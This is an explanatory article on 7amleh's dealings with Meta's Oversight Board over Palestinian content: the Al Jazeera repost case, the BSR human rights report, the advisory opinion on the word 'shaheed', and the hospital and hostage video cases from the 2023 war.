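# Nadim Nashif, 7amleh and Meta's Oversight Board on Palestinian content

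## How the Oversight Board works and how 7amleh first engaged with it

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, above all Palestinians' freedom to speak and find information online. Nadim Nashif founded it and is its executive director. Much of its work consists of documenting cases in which platforms removed posts or restricted accounts, sharing them with the companies, and publishing counts and reports. It also publishes weekly updates, such as *23 -29 September* (2022).

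Many of those cases concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook, Inc. until October 2021. The Oversight Board reviews some of Meta's decisions about posts. Meta pays for the Board but does not run it. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), the company puts money into a trust, cannot take it back, and appoints trustees who may not interfere in cases. The funding now runs through 2028, as the Board's co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but it can only advise on the rules. 7amleh has mostly complained about the rules and how Meta applies them to Palestinians in general.

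### From appeal to reply

Most cases start with a user who has lost an appeal inside Meta. That user gets a reference number and has 15 days to appeal to the Board. Only the person who posted the content or someone who reported it can do this, so an outside group cannot appeal on a stranger's behalf. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult.

The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), a practical guide without legal force, explains how the Board chooses cases. Staff filter the appeals into a longlist, and a committee of Board members narrows it to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers may then remove cases that the bylaws exclude, for example because a ruling could expose the company to criminal liability. The committee chooses from the remaining cases by majority vote.

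Once the Oversight Board has chosen a case, it describes the case on its website and invites comments from individuals and organisations, according to its *Public Comments* page. In the early years, people had two weeks to comment, according to a background document from the Board. The members deciding the case receive the comments, and they may also ask advocacy groups for briefs or consult academics and linguists. The Board also holds roundtables with invited groups, though the Rulebook contains no procedure for them and refers only to "stakeholder input". It is hard to tell how much difference the comments make. *Platforming the People's Perspectives*, a Stanford thesis, compared the comments with the outcomes of the Board's recommendations and found no observable relationship, although interviews with Board members, staff and civil society groups suggested that the comments helped somewhat.

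The panel has five members, at least one of them from the region that the post mainly affects, and the Board keeps their names secret. They can ask Meta questions, which it may refuse to answer on grounds such as privacy, law or relevance. If they cannot agree, the majority decides. The full Board reviews the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel. The process should take no more than 90 days from the announcement of the case. In an urgent case, the panel can rule within 30 days without a vote of the full Board or a review of public comments, as Gizmodo's *Meta's Oversight Board Will Now Fast-Track Case Reviews* reported.

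The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, which must carry it out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and act on them where it has the technical means. The Board can also make recommendations about Meta's rules, which Meta can reject but must answer publicly within 60 days (30 in 2021). *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reported that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025.

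A policy advisory opinion is only advice. Meta requests one, the full Board votes on whether to accept the request, and the Board takes comments for at least 21 days. A panel drafts the opinion, the full Board votes on it, and Meta again has 60 days to reply. The Board's opinion on "shaheed", an Arabic honorific for the dead, followed this process.

### Designation, strikes and classifiers

Almost all of 7amleh's dealings with the Board involve Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy. Under this policy, Meta designates certain groups, people and violent events by placing them on its own unpublished list. Designations often follow national terrorist lists. In 2021 the policy barred praise, substantive support and representation of anyone in the top tier of the list, and sharing a designated group's official statements counted as support. It allowed news reporting, neutral discussion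 and condemnation. Meta designates both Hamas and its armed wing, the al-Qassam Brigades. Because Hamas also governed Gaza, ordinary political talk there could easily trigger the policy.

A user who breaks a rule gets a strike, and strikes bring penalties. The consultancy BSR, which studied Meta's conduct in 2022, noted that Meta treats a violation of this policy as more severe than hate speech or incitement to violence, with longer restrictions and sometimes a ban on creating ads. Winning an appeal clears the strike, so a user who never appeals keeps it even if Meta was wrong.

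Meta flags many posts using classifiers, machine-learning models that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. If a post's score is above the confidence threshold, Meta acts, for instance by removing the post. Lowering the threshold catches more violations, but also more posts that do none of the harm the rule exists to prevent. Removing or restricting such posts is called over-enforcement, whether a machine or a person makes the mistake.

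### The Al Jazeera post

Israeli forces raided the Al-Aqsa Mosque on 10 May 2021, after weeks of protest over the planned eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. The al-Qassam Brigades gave Israel until six that evening to withdraw its soldiers from the mosque and Sheikh Jarrah. When the deadline passed, the Brigades and other armed groups fired rockets at Jerusalem, and eleven days of war followed. Al Jazeera's Arabic page had reported the ultimatum with a photo of two masked men in the Brigades' headbands and the words of the group's spokesman, Abu Ubaida. A Facebook user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared the report with the one-word comment "Ooh".

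The Oversight Board's September 2021 decision, *Shared Al Jazeera post*, records what happened next. Another user in Egypt reported the post as terrorism the same day, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it. The user appealed, and Meta sent the post to a second reviewer, in Southeast Asia, who knew no Arabic and worked from a machine translation. This reviewer upheld the removal. Meta later blamed a routing error for sending the post there. It made the account read-only for three days and barred it from livestreaming and advertising for 30 days.

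Al Jazeera's own post stayed up throughout. Its page was covered by cross-check, an extra layer of review that Meta gives to some high-profile accounts, but an ordinary user who shared the same post did not have that protection.

Once the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, concluded that it broke no rule, and restored it. Meta could not explain why two reviewers had thought otherwise, since it does not require moderators to record their reasons. The Board also asked whether Israel had made official or unofficial requests to remove content about the conflict, how many it had made, how many Meta had granted, and whether any concerned Al Jazeera. Meta replied that it had received no valid legal request about this user's post and declined to say more. It cited the bylaw that permits refusals but did not say which of the bylaw's grounds applied.

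The Board agreed that the removal had been a mistake. A legitimate outlet had published the news, other media had carried it widely, and individuals have as much right to repost news as the media have to publish it. Removing one person's share did little to reduce the threat. Some members worried that Al Jazeera had given so little context that its report could help the Brigades spread their message. Still, the Board was fairly lenient towards the moderators, because until June 2021 Meta had treated quoting a designated person as support unless the user explicitly stated another intent, and the user's comment, "Ooh", did not state one. Chris Gray, a former moderator, had suggested in a public comment that if two reviewers reached the same result, they may well have followed their instructions, in which case the instructions were at fault.

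Meta had already restored the post, so the binding part of the decision changed nothing on the platform. In its recommendations, the Board asked Meta to add criteria and examples for the three exceptions. It also asked Meta to translate rule changes promptly, because the June update had been available only in US English for close to two months. The Board called for an independent review of whether Meta moderates Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including its automated moderation, and for a transparent process for government removal requests, with published figures.

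### What 7amleh filed and what it signed

7amleh submitted its own comment under Nashif's name, number PC-10169 in the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-009-FB-UA*. It was one of only three from the Middle East and North Africa among the 26 that the Board received. Nashif asked the Board to uphold the restoration. He argued that Palestinians use Facebook to judge the risk of violence around them and to hold leaders to account for their statements, and that they cannot do this if they are not allowed to share those statements. He wrote that during May 7amleh had documented hundreds of takedowns of posts that broke no rule and had shared them with Facebook. The comment's main text proposes no policy changes, though it came with an attachment.

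Other groups made the proposals, and some drew on 7amleh's work. Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic urged the Board to recommend a full, independent and public audit of moderation in Palestine, which is close to what the Board later recommended. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, cited 7amleh's figures for removed posts. One organisation, which withheld its name, wrote that it stood in support of 7amleh. Jewish Voice for Peace opened with nearly the same sentence as Nashif, so at least some of these groups had probably coordinated. Among the opponents, a professor who also withheld their name argued that a threat adds nothing to debate and that Meta should have removed Al Jazeera's original post too.

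The Board's decision links the independent review to allegations in the comments that Palestinians were being silenced and that Meta left up incitement against Israeli civilians. It does not single out 7amleh. Any influence 7amleh had here is easier to see in the evidence it supplied to others than in its own filing.

On 24 September 2021, after the ruling, 7amleh and eight other groups, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Mnemonic and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, issued a joint statement. 7amleh and Access Now each published it as *The Oversight Board's decision on Palestine* (2021), with the demands numbered in Access Now's version. The groups welcomed the decision and said that Instagram had removed or restricted at least 250 pieces of content between 6 and 19 May, and that Facebook had removed at least 179, the same figures that Fatafta had attributed to 7amleh. They suspected that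 the true total ran into the thousands but had no way to measure it, and a tally of reported cases cannot give an error rate. They also objected to the second reviewer's lack of Arabic and to the penalties on the account. The Board had made no recommendation on either issue.

The five demands overlap with the Board's recommendations only in part.

| Joint statement | Oversight Board |
|---|---|
| A full, independent, public audit of moderation concerning Palestine, and joint work with civil society to fix what it finds | An independent review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation, including incitement against any target, with a public report |
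| Full figures on legal and voluntary requests from the Israeli government and its Cyber Unit, and on Meta's compliance; appeals for users | A transparent process and published figures for requests from all governments |
| Public notice of where automation moderates content related to Palestine, with error rates and the classifiers in use | Automation as one subject of the independent review |
| Publication of the rules and lists on terrorism and extremism, or at least statistics about the list | Criteria and examples for the exceptions; nothing on publishing the list |
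| A general commitment to design policies on Palestinian content together with civil society | No equivalent |

The Board framed the review so that it could find fault in either direction, while the questions in the joint statement were only about Palestine. The Cyber Unit, singled out in the statement, is part of Israel's Ministry of Justice and asks platforms to remove posts voluntarily, without a court order. According to Fatafta's comment, the unit made more than 1,010 requests to social media companies in the first ten days of May, over half of them to Facebook, and said that Facebook had granted 48%. Meta published nothing on such requests, so nobody outside could check the figure.

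### The BSR report

Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to conduct the review and, when announcing the results, said it had done so following the Board's recommendation (Meta, 2022). Meta (2025) later added that planning had begun before the Board made its recommendation, so the recommendation may have shaped the study more than it prompted it. BSR finished the work in April 2022 and released the report that September, as Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

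BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people on both sides, and reviewed individual cases and internal data. It concluded that Meta's actions in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and right to equal treatment. Arabic content had more over-enforcement per user than Hebrew content. Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate, partly because the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. More rule-breaking content stayed up in Hebrew, because Meta lacked that classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators just before the crisis. But BSR also found that Meta had wrongly penalized some Israeli accounts and missed some praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis.

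Several of BSR's suggested causes recall the Al Jazeera case. Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic because they were trained on those reviewers' decisions. The caseload rose as much as tenfold on peak days. Wrongful removals left users with false strikes, which made their other posts harder to find. A worker at an outsourcing firm copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which hid posts about the mosque from search results.

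On the Board's question about bias, BSR found no sign of intentional bias, which it defined as deliberately treating some people differently. It did find various instances of unintentional bias, where neutral-looking rules affect some people more than others. One was the policy on dangerous organisations, because legal lists of terrorist groups concentrate on Muslim ones and because the policy had no exception for praising a designated body for something it did as a government.

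BSR acknowledged that its comparison between the languages was limited by a lack of data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts in the region actually broke the rules. A higher rate of detection in Arabic could therefore reflect more violations, more scrutiny or both. The finding about wrongful removals is better supported because it also drew on individual cases, but BSR judged the underlying data not good enough to publish and said its report was not an audit. BSR made 21 recommendations, and Lawfare reported that Meta committed to carrying out ten of them and parts of four more.

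Nashif publicly welcomed the report but was less positive about Meta. In *Meta and human rights in Palestine*, Nashif (2022) wrote that the report might prove a landmark and credited the Board's recommendation with getting Meta to respond at all. He listed a human rights policy among the steps that followed and judged those steps minor progress at best. His chronology is slightly off, because Meta announced the policy in March 2021, six months before the Board's decision.

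7amleh also signed a joint response with about 70 other organisations, published as Human Rights Watch's *Statement Regarding BSR's HRA for Meta on Palestine & Israel* (2022). The signatories praised BSR's work but rejected its description of the bias as "unintentional". They argued that civil society had been telling Meta about the problem for years, and that a company that knows of a bias and leaves it in place has made it intentional. The disagreement is partly about definitions, so both could be right about the facts. BSR looked for a purpose to favour or harm a group, while the signatories were describing something closer to wilful neglect, which doesn't really fit either of BSR's two categories.

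Their other objection was that BSR had underestimated the Israeli government. They wrote that the Cyber Unit sends Meta tens of thousands of requests a year and that Meta has historically complied with around 90% of them. Fatafta's comment gave a much lower rate, 48%, but it covered ten days, while theirs covered a longer, unspecified period. They also cited 7amleh's own index of racism and hate speech, which showed fifteen times as much violent speech between 6 and 21 May 2021 as in the same weeks of 2020. They called on Meta to build a lexicon of Hebrew hate speech.

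### A test with removed posts

In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) had outsiders assess posts that Facebook had deleted. Neither BSR nor 7amleh published the removed posts for outsiders to judge. On 23 May 2021 the researchers put out a form asking Arab Facebook users to submit their deleted posts. Of 588 responses, 448 were complete enough to use, and 82% of those concerned the conflict. The researchers then hired 106 annotators from Arab countries and had ten of them assess each post against an Arabic translation of Facebook's standards. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had removed them. To screen out careless or partisan work, the researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and dropped anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right.

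In 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements, the annotator found no violation. None of the ten annotators found a violation in 28% of the posts, while at least seven found one in a third of them. They mostly agreed that hate speech, including against Jews, should be removed, and disagreed with Facebook mainly over posts supporting Palestinians or armed groups. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two thirds of the users had appealed to Facebook, but only 16 had their restriction lifted.

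This is limited support for the claim of over-enforcement. The posts came from people with a grievance, 93% of whom called Facebook highly biased, and only 4% of the responses came from Palestine. Two of the three researchers disclose that they sympathise with the Palestinians. More seriously, the annotators did not have Meta's list of designated people. One of the deleted posts was a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, which annotators saw as common decency and Facebook may have read as praise of a terrorist. In such a case the moderators may have applied the rule correctly, and the annotators may just have a different idea of praise. Magdy and colleagues also had no non-Arab annotators and no removed posts from the Israeli side, so their results cannot confirm or refute BSR's comparison between Arabic and Hebrew.

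## The opinion on the word "shaheed"

Meta used to treat calling a designated person "shaheed" as praise, whatever else the post said, and required moderators to remove the post. The rule applied to people in the top tier of Meta's list and to unnamed members of the groups on it. That tier includes drug traffickers as well as armed groups. The usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. According to the Oversight Board's advisory opinion of March 2024, *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, a removal also brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension sooner than an ordinary one.

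Users had little chance of knowing this. The only hint in Meta's public rules was an example of forbidden praise, a sentence calling the American bomber Timothy McVeigh a martyr, or "shaheed" in the Arabic version. Nothing in the rules indicated that the exceptions were unavailable.

The Board described several kinds of post that Meta would remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road named after a designated person, and the complaint counts as praise because the road's name includes the honorific "shaheed". In another, a human rights defender describes a state's summary execution of a designated person, calls the victim "shaheed" and condemns the government's counterterrorism policy.

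News outlets had slightly more freedom to use the word than these examples suggest. In its request to the Board, Meta (2023) explained that an outlet could quote someone else using the word, and that Meta removed the report only if the outlet used the word in its own voice. But in some places the word is customary, and reporters in Pakistan use it for designated people whose ideology they do not share. Facebook also penalizes pages sooner than personal accounts, which made the rule riskier for news outlets than for ordinary users.

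### Meta's three options

Meta had doubts about the rule well before it asked the Board for an opinion. It began a review in the spring of 2020 and consulted 44 outside experts and groups, whom it did not name publicly, but could not settle on a replacement. In its request of 8 February 2023, it estimated that "shaheed" caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It based this estimate on the impressions of its policy experts and moderators rather than a count. An analysis of two months of moderation in 2021 and 2022 did find that the word accounted for the largest single category of removals under the policy on dangerous organisations. Meta admitted that it might be removing a lot of speech that praised nobody.

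Meta also had no concrete data linking this use of the word to violence. It listed three court cases, from Denmark, Israel and the United States, in which the word was part of the evidence. In the Danish and American cases, the defendant had told someone in a chat that he wanted to die a shaheed. These messages are evidence of the defendants' own plans, but they show little about the effect of using the word for someone already dead.

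Meta offered the Board three options:

1. Keep removing every post that uses the word for a designated person.
2. Allow the word in contexts that the policy already permits, such as news, academic debate or condemnation, as long as the post contains no other praise or support and no signal of violence, such as a pictured weapon.
3. Allow the word unless the post contains other praise, support or representation, or a signal of violence.

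Under the second option, the reviewer must first establish that the post fits a permitted context, so a post that simply mourns a designated person, without making its purpose clear, would be removed. Under the third, the reviewer goes straight to the other violations and signals, and the same post could stay up. Meta expected the second option to cost more and produce more mistakes, because it would have to train reviewers and classifiers to recognise the permitted contexts. Under the third, Meta would remove the least content and reviewers could largely ignore the word.

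### Nashif's argument

In March 2024, Nashif argued that context must decide whether a post breaks the rules, because most of the people called "shaheed" are civilians. That premise alone doesn't support his conclusion, since Meta's ban covered only designated people. According to Meta's request, users could call anyone else "shaheed" as long as the post broke no other rule, so a mother could use the word for a child killed in an airstrike. Nashif's argument counts against the ban only if a strict rule about designated people also causes wrongful removals of posts about others.

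The Oversight Board found in its opinion that the ban led to more mistaken removals of posts about people who were not designated, because it discouraged anyone from looking at the context. In one of its examples, someone who has lost a relative in a terrorist attack calls the relative "shaheed" and condemns the attackers by name. The post breaks no rule, but a moderator or a machine can easily misjudge it because it contains both the word and the names of designated people. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, the Board's co-chair, made the same point about posts on dead loved ones in the Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*.

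The mechanism is plausible, but the Board had no figure for how often it happens. Meta told the Board that it tests accuracy across a policy area and does not focus on individual types of violation. A system can be accurate on average and still make many mistakes on posts containing one word.

The Board had some evidence for Nashif's premise. After October 2023 it commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the rest described Palestinian casualties in Gaza without mentioning a designated person or group. However, the researchers could see only posts that were still on the platforms, so the true number supporting Hamas was probably higher. The review also could not show how many posts about casualties Meta had deleted by mistake. If anything, it showed that Meta left up thousands of posts that used the word for the dead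 in Gaza.

Even with the extra step, the argument only supports considering context instead of imposing a ban. It gives no reason to prefer Meta's third option to its second.

### What the Board recommended

The Board had almost finished its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It delayed publication to study how people were using "shaheed" during the war, and asked Meta whether its analysis had changed. Meta answered that the crisis had not changed how people used the word or Meta's view of which options were workable. The Board published the opinion on 26 March 2024.

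The Board accepted that preventing terrorist violence was a legitimate reason to restrict speech, but objected that a total ban on the word went further than necessary. "Shaheed" can refer to a soldier, the victim of an attack or someone who died in a natural disaster, and is also a first name and a surname. The ban mainly affected Arabic speakers and Muslims who speak other languages that have borrowed the word. The Board was especially worried about places where designated groups hold power. Journalists there might avoid reporting on these groups for fear of losing their pages, and residents may speak of the groups respectfully for their own safety without intending praise.

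The Board chose a version of the third option with fewer signals of violence. Meta had taken its six signals from internal guidance on incitement. In the public version of that policy, signals like these relate to temporary risks at particular places, such as a protest or a polling station. The Board thought applying all six to every use of "shaheed" would be too broad.

| Signal proposed by Meta | The Board's answer |
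|---|---|
| A pictured weapon | Keep |
| A stated intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so | Keep |
| A reference to a known violent incident | Keep only for events that Meta has designated |
| Military language | Drop as too broad |
| A reference to arson, looting or other destruction | Drop as too broad |
| Support or calls for violence against people | Drop, since the rule on incitement already forbids it |

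The Board went further than Meta's third option in one respect, by asking that the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation apply even when a post contained a signal of violence, because news reports about a dead fighter often show the fighter armed. This brings back some of the difficult judgements that made the second option resource-intensive. The Board conceded that it added complexity, but reviewers would make those judgements only for posts that contained a signal or another possible violation.

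The first three of the opinion's seven recommendations would put this into practice by having Meta stop presuming that the word always breaks the rules, publish examples of posts that do, and change its instructions to reviewers. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* records the company's later response to the first and third.

The other four recommendations concern the list and the systems Meta uses to enforce its rules. The Board asked Meta to explain how it designates people, groups and events, and to publish the number in each tier along with yearly additions and removals. It also asked for regular audits of the list. In 2022 Meta had designated fewer than 1,000 entities and used its delisting process fewer than ten times. The sixth recommendation was to explain how Meta measures the accuracy of its reviewers and automated systems, and to publish classifier results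 that outsiders can compare across languages. These should include the share of flagged posts that break the rules and the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier finds. The last was to explain how classifiers work and how Meta sets the confidence thresholds for ignoring a post, sending it to a reviewer or removing it.

In December 2023 Meta had replaced its ban on praise with bans on "glorification" and on "unclear references" to designated people. The ban on unclear references includes positive references that do not glorify violence. The Board left that ban in place and said only that Meta could not treat the word "shaheed" by itself as enough to violate it. A short post mourning a designated person might therefore still be either allowed or removed.

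### Objections and dissent

CyberWell, a non-profit that tracks antisemitism online, wanted Meta to keep the ban and enforce it better. In *Policy Advisory Opinion 2023-01*, its founder, Cohen Montemayor (2023), told the Board that the group's software had flagged more than 400 posts containing "shaheed" as probably antisemitic. Analysts then examined about 300 posts on Facebook and found some that broke the existing rule but were still up, including one that called Ahmed Yassin a shaheed and a hero. In the collection that Magdy and colleagues studied, Facebook had deleted even a prayer for Yassin, so its enforcement was at least inconsistent. Of 68 posts in CyberWell's sample that contained both "shaheed" and "Jews", the group flagged 16 (24%) as antisemitic.

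The sample shows gaps in enforcement but not how common they are, because CyberWell searched for combinations such as "shaheed" with "hero" or "Hamas" and selected posts that its software had flagged. Missed violations also don't show that Meta's removals were correct, since a company can both miss bad posts and delete harmless ones. The 24% is even weaker as an argument about the word, since Cohen Montemayor acknowledged that the word and the antisemitic claims had no direct connection in the examples given. One example was a conspiracy theory that Jews control Al Jazeera. In Ynetnews' *Meta to consider loosening content moderation standards on use of 'Shahid'*, she described the same 24% as "promoting violent antisemitism", which was more than her filing had claimed.

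Meta could have removed many of CyberWell's examples under any of the three options. Meta's guidance to reviewers already listed "hero" as a word of praise, so the post about Yassin would have violated the policy even without the word "shaheed". The choice of option mattered more for a post that mourned two leaders of Islamic Jihad as shaheeds among the dead of Gaza. The third option would allow that post if it contained no weapon and no other violation. CyberWell wanted such posts removed, and someone who thinks the honorific itself encourages violence will agree.

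CyberWell also wanted Meta to act against praise for attackers outside recognised terrorist groups. Meta may already have been doing some of this. Its list includes the perpetrators of attacks that it has designated, and Ynetnews reported that the company applied the rule to lone attackers and to newer groups such as the Lion's Den. CyberWell also proposed monitoring the plural, "shuhada". New Zealand's government told the Board in its own comment that it had used that word for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings.

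The Combat Antisemitism Movement, an international coalition, attacked the opinion after it was published. Its chief executive, Sacha Roytman, said that the recommendation could look like "a green light for the glorification of murder". In *CAM Urges Meta to Reject Oversight Board's Recommendation to End Ban*, he also said that people overwhelmingly use the word to glorify terror. He gave no figures, and the Board's review of posts suggests otherwise, even allowing for the deleted posts that it could not include. CyberWell was more practical. In *Shaheed*, it called the ban a safeguard that was now gone and urged Meta to spend more on enforcing its remaining rules.

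Harash (2024), in *Language Matters*, imagined Facebook filled with pictures of armed men and Hamas flags at the funeral of the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, with captions about thousands mourning the "shaheed". She warned that Meta might soon treat such posts as neutral. She is wrong about most of them, because a picture of a weapon is one of the three signals that the Board kept, but a news report with the same picture and caption could stay up under the reporting exception.

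The Board had already considered the fear that many small tributes might together make terrorism seem normal. It accepted that some people use the word to endorse violence, and that individual cases link a desire for martyrdom to violent acts. But it found no research showing that the word itself causes violence, and judged the damage to free expression more tangible. It also pointed out that Meta's remaining rules would still remove glorification, support for designated groups, hate speech and incitement. Meta would normally also remove a post that called a 7 October attacker "shaheed" and mentioned the attack, because it had designated the attack.

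A minority of the Board disagreed. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to honour killers, which can help them radicalise and recruit. Others pointed out that nobody had adequate data on the harm linked to the word or on the extent of over-enforcement, and preferred to err on the side of safety. Some thought Meta's second option was a better compromise despite the practical problems. The point about data is strong. The majority could show that the rule removed harmless posts by design, as Meta admitted, but it could not quantify either the harm or the over-enforcement.

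### 7amleh's part in the opinion

The Board received 101 public comments, including 72 from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. It cited about a dozen by number, including those from SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut; the Palestine Institute for Public Diplomacy; and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) together with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL).

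The opinion does not name 7amleh or tie it to a comment, a roundtable or a joint submission. 7amleh may still have taken part, because the Board left most of the comments uncited and the opinion does not list who attended the Board's five roundtables, one of which covered Southwest Asia and North Africa. But while SMEX (2024) welcomed "the incorporation of our insights into" the opinion, 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update 22* (2024) passed on the Board's summary and mentioned no contribution by 7amleh.

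A year before Nashif's statement, *Comment on Meta's Approach to the Term "Shaheed"* (Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, 2023) also argued against the ban to the Board. Submitted on behalf of members of the Integrity Institute, it argued that treating the word as praise undermined freedom of expression. The Board cited the comment repeatedly.

7amleh's documented connection to the opinion is indirect. In their joint comment, EFF (2023) and ECNL named it among the groups that protested in 2021 when platforms removed posts about Sheikh Jarrah. The Board cited the BSR report on the unequal effect of Meta's policies. NGO Monitor's *The Influence of Political Advocacy NGOs on Meta's Human Rights Content Moderation* (2023) reports that Mona Shtaya of 7amleh acknowledged at a webinar in November 2022 that the group had spoken to BSR during that study.

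Some of the recommendations resemble demands in a September 2021 joint statement that 7amleh signed, such as statistics about the list and error rates for automated moderation. This is weak evidence that 7amleh influenced the Board, because several other groups asked for similar things in their comments, and the Board, in one of its first cases, had asked Meta to publish the whole list.

Some critics nevertheless thought that 7amleh had too much access. In April 2023 Ynetnews wrote that the organisation had "concerning associations with terrorist organizations", without saying which. It added that 7amleh had hosted the Board at its events and had appeared at the Board's own events alongside Khaled Mansour, a Board member from Egypt. After the opinion came out, the news agency JNS called 7amleh "terrorism-linked" in *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta's move to end ban on 'shaheed'*, also without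 giving evidence, and repeated the point about the events. Neither article gave dates for the events or reported that anyone there had discussed the rule on "shaheed".

Cohen Montemayor told Ynetnews that anti-Israel activists, including some on the Board, had petitioned Meta to change the rule. The Board and the 2021 campaign probably did not prompt Meta's review, because it began a year before that campaign. The 44 parties that Meta consulted at that stage included digital rights organisations, so 7amleh may have been among them, but Meta published no names.

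The complaint about Mansour is stronger, because he had publicly linked the proposed change to Palestinians' freedom of expression while the Board was still considering it. NGO Monitor, an Israeli group that scrutinises human rights organisations, argued that members should recuse themselves from cases on which they have commented publicly. Because the panels are secret, outsiders cannot check whether he helped draft the opinion. Even if he did, he was only one of the Board's 23 members.

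NGO Monitor's charges against 7amleh itself mostly concern the 2021 case, but they are more detailed than those in the press. It accused 7amleh of defending posts that celebrate attacks on Israelis, and reproduced Facebook posts by 7amleh officials. According to NGO Monitor, Ahmad Qadi, who monitors and documents removals for 7amleh, shared pictures of a deadly attack on a Jerusalem synagogue in 2015 and commented "Heroes". He joined 7amleh six years later, and NGO Monitor also quotes posts in support of "resistance" from his time there. NGO Monitor called on Meta to end all cooperation with 7amleh.

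Qadi had rejected similar accusations before NGO Monitor published its report. In a July 2022 post that NGO Monitor quotes, he complained, speaking for himself, of "a campaign of defamation and incitement" against him under the pretext of terrorism. If NGO Monitor's quotations are accurate, they give outsiders good reason to check how 7amleh decides that a removal was wrongful. They matter less for the opinion on "shaheed", because the Board could rely on Meta's admission that its rule removed speech that praised nobody.

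## The wartime cases of 2023 and 2024

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza led to far more appeals to the Oversight Board. On 7 December, the Board reported that the daily average of appeals users marked as related to the Middle East and North Africa had almost tripled in the first weeks. It also announced two cases that day, one about an Instagram video from Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City and the other about a Facebook video of an Israeli woman's abduction. The Board used its expedited procedure for the first time and ruled on both cases on 19 December. It did not have time to take public comments, so 7amleh could not file one.

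### The video from Al-Shifa Hospital

A user posted the hospital video in the second week of November, during Israel's ground offensive in northern Gaza. It shows people, including children, lying injured or lifeless after a strike on or near the hospital. One child, apparently dead, has a severe head injury. In a caption in Arabic and English, the user blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged human rights groups and news organisations.

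The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* records that Meta removed the post and rejected the user's appeal without human review. A classifier removed the post under the rule on violent and graphic content. Meta's system then automatically rejected the appeal because the classifier had high confidence that the post broke the rule. The user appealed to the Board, arguing that the post did not incite violence and that the removal was biased against the suffering of Palestinians.

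The rule forbids videos of people or dead bodies outside medical settings if internal organs are visible. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video and could not tell whether it showed internal organs. It decided the post should have stayed up either way, because the user was trying to raise awareness. Meta restored it behind a warning screen that adults can click through, hid it from users under 18 and stopped Instagram from recommending it to adults. It also arranged for identical videos to stay up behind the same screen.

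The Board overturned the removal and approved the warning screen, which lets adults decide whether to watch. But it objected to leaving the post out of recommendations, which reduces the number of adults who come across it. The Board thought this unjustified for a post of such public interest.

The Board also found a gap in Meta's rule on internal organs. Meta's stated rationale allows graphic posts that raise awareness of war or human rights abuses, but the rule gave reviewers no option to keep such a video up behind a warning screen, and Meta's automated systems did not seem able to do so either. A classifier could therefore apply the rule correctly and still remove a post that Meta wanted to keep.

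### The hostage video

The second user posted the abduction video about a week after the attack. In it, a woman on the back of a motorbike begs her kidnappers not to kill her, and captors march a man away. The caption urged people to watch the video to understand the horror of that day.

Meta had designated the attack under its Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, which forbade footage of the moment of such an attack on visible victims, even in posts condemning it. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, Meta had added the video to a bank of known footage so that its systems could remove identical copies automatically. This removal therefore did not depend on a classifier's confidence threshold. The user received no strike because Meta had suspended strikes for removals of this kind.

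Meanwhile, hostages' families, including the family of the woman in the video, had begun using such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government and news media were using them to counter denials of the attack. Around 20 October Meta began to allow the footage behind a warning screen, but only from accounts in cross-check, the extra review for high-profile accounts that had covered Al Jazeera's page in 2021. On 16 November it extended the exception to everyone, but only for posts made after that date. The user's post was a month too old to qualify, and Meta restored it only after the Board had picked the case. Meta did not announce the exception until 5 December.

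The Board held that the original removal had followed Meta's policy and that the policy had been justified in the first days. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages, there were fears of livestreamed executions, and the Geneva Conventions protect hostages from public curiosity. But the Board found that an exception had become justified before 16 November and that Meta had been too slow to make it. It overturned the removal, approved the warning screen and again objected to the limit on recommendations.

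The Board also criticised how Meta had used cross-check. Meta had always described the programme as a way to prevent mistakes, but here Meta used it to apply a more permissive rule to some users than to everyone else.

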